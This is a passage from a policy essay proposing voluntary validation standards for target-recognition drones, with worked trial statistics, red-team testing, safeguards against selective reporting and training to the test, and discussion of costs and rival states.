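Allies could still give each other a real incentive to meet a voluntary validation standard. Patriot missiles killed allied airmen in Iraq in 2003, so any member of a coalition has good reason to ask what its partners' weapons might mistake for the enemy. It could refuse to let an ally's drones search for targets near its troops until they had met the standard. Enemies could not use this incentive to make each other comply.

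### A sample standard

None of these texts sets an error rate for target recognition. Suppose the consortium requires that the drone wrongly mark fewer than 1% of the civilian vehicles it encounters. The drone must meet this limit in each of the 12 combinations of terrain (farmland, woodland or towns), weather (clear or hazy) and camera (colour or infrared).

Each trial is one encounter with a civilian vehicle on an unarmed flight, and the drone fails if it marks the vehicle as a target. By the exact version of the 3/n rule, the army needs 299 trials without a failure in each combination to support the 1% limit at 95% confidence, or 12 × 299 = 3,588 in all. Spreading 299 trials over all twelve combinations would not be enough, because with about 25 failure-free trials in each, the upper bound on the failure rate in any one of them would be about 11%.

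A rule that allows no failures can reject even very good drones. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the standard's limit, has a 74% chance of passing one combination but only a 3% chance of passing all twelve, since 0.999³⁵⁸⁸ is about 0.03. A fairer rule would require 773 trials per combination and allow up to three failures in each. This would support the same 1% limit with the same confidence, and the same drone would pass all twelve about 91% of the time, but the army would have to run 9,276 trials instead of 3,588.

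The army has to choose between these rules before testing starts. If it plans for 299 trials and switches to the longer series only after seeing a failure, it gives a bad drone a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

Next, in the adversarial trials, a red team tries to make the drone mark civilian vehicles as targets, for example by laying printed sheets on their roofs. The team works at three levels of access: knowing nothing about the model, knowing which public model the developers started from, and holding a captured copy. At each level it gets a month to find its best trick in each of the 12 combinations. The army then tests that trick in 59 fresh encounters, because 59 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). This adds 12 × 3 × 59 = 2,124 trials.

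| Part of the standard | Encounters | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trials | 3,588, no failures | Under 1% of civilian vehicles marked, in each combination |
| Adversarial trials | 2,124, no failures | Under 5% marked, against the best trick found |
| Checks in service | 200 at a time | Two or more errors trigger new tests |

The last row involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed problems. If the drone's failure rate is still 0.1%, a batch of 200 checked encounters has about a 2% chance of containing two or more errors. If the rate has risen to 2%, the chance is 91%. The batches have to come from unarmed flights, or from attacks that somebody has examined afterwards.

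New tests should also be required when the model is retrained, the camera is changed, the drone is moved to terrain or weather outside the twelve combinations, or the enemy captures an intact drone. After a capture, the red team's results for a captured copy describe the actual threat. Retraining is the most awkward trigger because the wartime army that flies 50 times a day updates its model every three weeks, while the ordinary trials alone would take 72 days, assuming one useful encounter per flight.

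A practical compromise is to test each new model on recordings of the trials and to repeat the full flights once a year, or sooner if the models start making different kinds of mistakes. The recordings must include some that the developers have never seen, because otherwise a new model may pass by having memorised them.

Even a drone that passes every test may be unfit for a particular place. In the farming district with forty tractors for every tank, a drone that recognises 98% of tanks and marks 1% of tractors would be right about only 71% of the vehicles it marks. To reach 95% there, it could mark no more than about 0.13% of tractors, the limit worked out for the UN clause. Showing this in all twelve combinations would take roughly 28,000 error-free trials in total. A commander would still have to combine the certificate with a count of local traffic.

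The figures also do not cover snow, which is not among the twelve combinations, or tricks that the red team did not think of, and they cannot show whether a correctly recognised bus is carrying soldiers that day. The 299 trials also have to be independent, and thirty passes over the same ten tractors would not be.

### Secrecy and cheating

Armies will object that an enemy can exploit the information in a standard. The standard itself contains little an enemy could use, since knowing that a drone must pass 299 trials in haze does not help anyone hide from it. Test results are more sensitive, because an enemy with even a list of the conditions in which a drone has passed can try to hide from it in any others.

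*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* sensibly proposes that states publish their documentation standards, their criteria for how rigorous a test must be, and their procedures for legal review. They could keep the results secret. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* acknowledges a subtler problem: advice on making weapons reliable also helps an adversary make its own weapons reliable. The paper leaves each state to weigh this against the danger of facing an adversary whose weapons are unsafe. For errors against civilians, the choice seems fairly easy, because helping a rival's drone avoid attacking tractors hardly increases the threat to any army.

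Secrecy makes cheating easier, and a state can cheat without falsifying anything. Suppose a drone using its infrared camera in haze over woodland marks 1% of civilian vehicles as targets, but makes no errors in other conditions. It has a 5% chance of passing the ordinary trials. If the army tests 14 nearly identical versions and reports only a version that passes, it has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of getting at least one pass to report.

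Medical researchers are also tempted to discard failed trials, so they register trials in advance to keep failures from being dropped unnoticed. Members could likewise deposit the model's fingerprint and the test plan with the consortium before each test series. A member determined to cheat could still rehearse in secret. Registration would mainly stop officials from persuading themselves that a failed series didn't count, which is a more common and more innocent kind of cheating.

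### Training to the test

If the consortium published its twelve combinations, developers would tune their models to them, even without meaning to cheat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn about this kind of repeated tuning, and their own benchmarks would be vulnerable to it too.

The remedy is to draw the test conditions by lot after the developer has handed over the finished model. For example, the consortium could list five terrains, four kinds of weather and three sensors, which makes 60 combinations, and draw 12 of them. If the drone performs badly in 10 of the 60, the draw will include at least one of those 10 in 91% of cases. If it performs badly in only three, the draw will miss all three about half the time. A fixed, published list would be even less reliable, because the developer could avoid every bad combination.

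Some randomly drawn test conditions, such as haze over a wood, would require an army to wait months for the right weather. Simulation could cover some of these conditions if the army had checked the simulator against real flights.

### Rivals who stay out

The United States and China refused to endorse a non-binding text in A Coruña, which is a bad sign for anything stricter. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments face a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. Some participants were uneasy about endorsing more specific policies even without legal force, and a table of error rates would be very specific.

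But testing is not simply a sacrifice. Let s be the military value of fielding a weapon some months early, q the chance that the omitted tests would have revealed a serious fault, and L the loss that the fault would cause the army itself. In purely selfish terms, skipping the tests pays only if

s > q × L.

An army gains no advantage over a rival that tests if its own untested drones attack its lorries. The dilemma is therefore weaker than it looks for faults that hurt the army that owns the weapon, but it is much stronger for faults that hurt foreign civilians, because L excludes harm to them. A selfish army would check that the drone finds tanks and spares its own side, but might not check whether it also attacks civilian tractors. Shared standards would add most for faults that hurt civilians, but these are also the faults for which voluntary membership gives the least assurance that anyone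 will follow the standards.

China and the United States, the two largest absentees, may have different reasons. An analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes China's refusal partly to vague phrases such as "responsible use". A precise standard would meet that complaint, if it is sincere, and Chinese experts' participation in the CNAS dialogue is mildly encouraging. American objections are more fundamental. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, warning of "a global governance regime", Just Security reports.

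The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* asks whether middle powers will proceed without the major powers. They could, and doing so would probably be worthwhile. Several of the states that endorsed the A Coruña document build or use armed drones, and a manufacturer that wanted to sell to them would have to meet their standard. The standard would not restrain Russia in Zaporizhzhia, but delaying it until Russia joined would not do so either.

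### Cost

If each encounter in the sample standard cost €500, an assumed figure covering fuel, staff and a tractor driver's time, the 5,712 trials would cost about €2.9 million. That would be a very small expense for a large defence ministry in a major drone programme. Repeating the trials for a new model every three weeks would cost about €49 million a year, a noticeable expense even for such a ministry.

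Smaller states would struggle with even one round, but the consortium could reduce the expense. The ordinary trials need civilian vehicles, which are not secret, so members could pool recordings of their own farm machinery, buses and lorries in local weather, and keep part of the collection hidden from developers. A country importing a drone could then check how it performs on vehicles like its own without staging thousands of encounters. NATO members also have places to run the remaining flights. NATO's network for defence start-ups had 182 test centres by March 2024, and its range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first TEVV campaign two years later.

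### Whether standards would legitimise the weapons

Some opponents of autonomous weapons want a ban, and a validation standard can look like a way to avoid one. Once a drone has a certificate, its manufacturer will advertise the certificate, and a commander may treat it as permission to use the drone. A government could also cite its membership of the consortium as proof that a treaty is unnecessary, while the GGE is supposed to be developing one.

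Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ban AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons and from commanding human soldiers. They want other AI-enabled weapons regulated rather than banned, arguing that such weapons are already in service. This is persuasive for drones that hunt tanks or radars, because refusing to write a standard for them would not take any of them out of service.

The CNAS experts' preference for a forum over a treaty is less persuasive, since states can have both. The UN rules for automated cars rest on treaties that seldom change, while a technical forum revises the details. A treaty on LAWS could likewise require members to test their weapons and let the consortium set the number of trials. The experts left room for this by asking governments to consider which of their practices could become legally binding. They also recommended that, until states have more experience, they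 follow the precautionary principle, which calls for caution, pause and review when a new product's effects are disputed or unknown.

The objection is strongest for weapons that would select people as targets. To certify one, the consortium would have to decide how often the weapon may fail to recognise someone who is surrendering. If the limit were 1%, the sample standard would require 299 convincing staged surrenders in every combination of terrain, weather and sensor, but actors who are not afraid of dying may not behave like people who are. Publishing any permitted failure rate would also imply that states had accepted the resulting deaths. The consortium could decline to write a standard for such weapons and explain that it knows of no adequate test.
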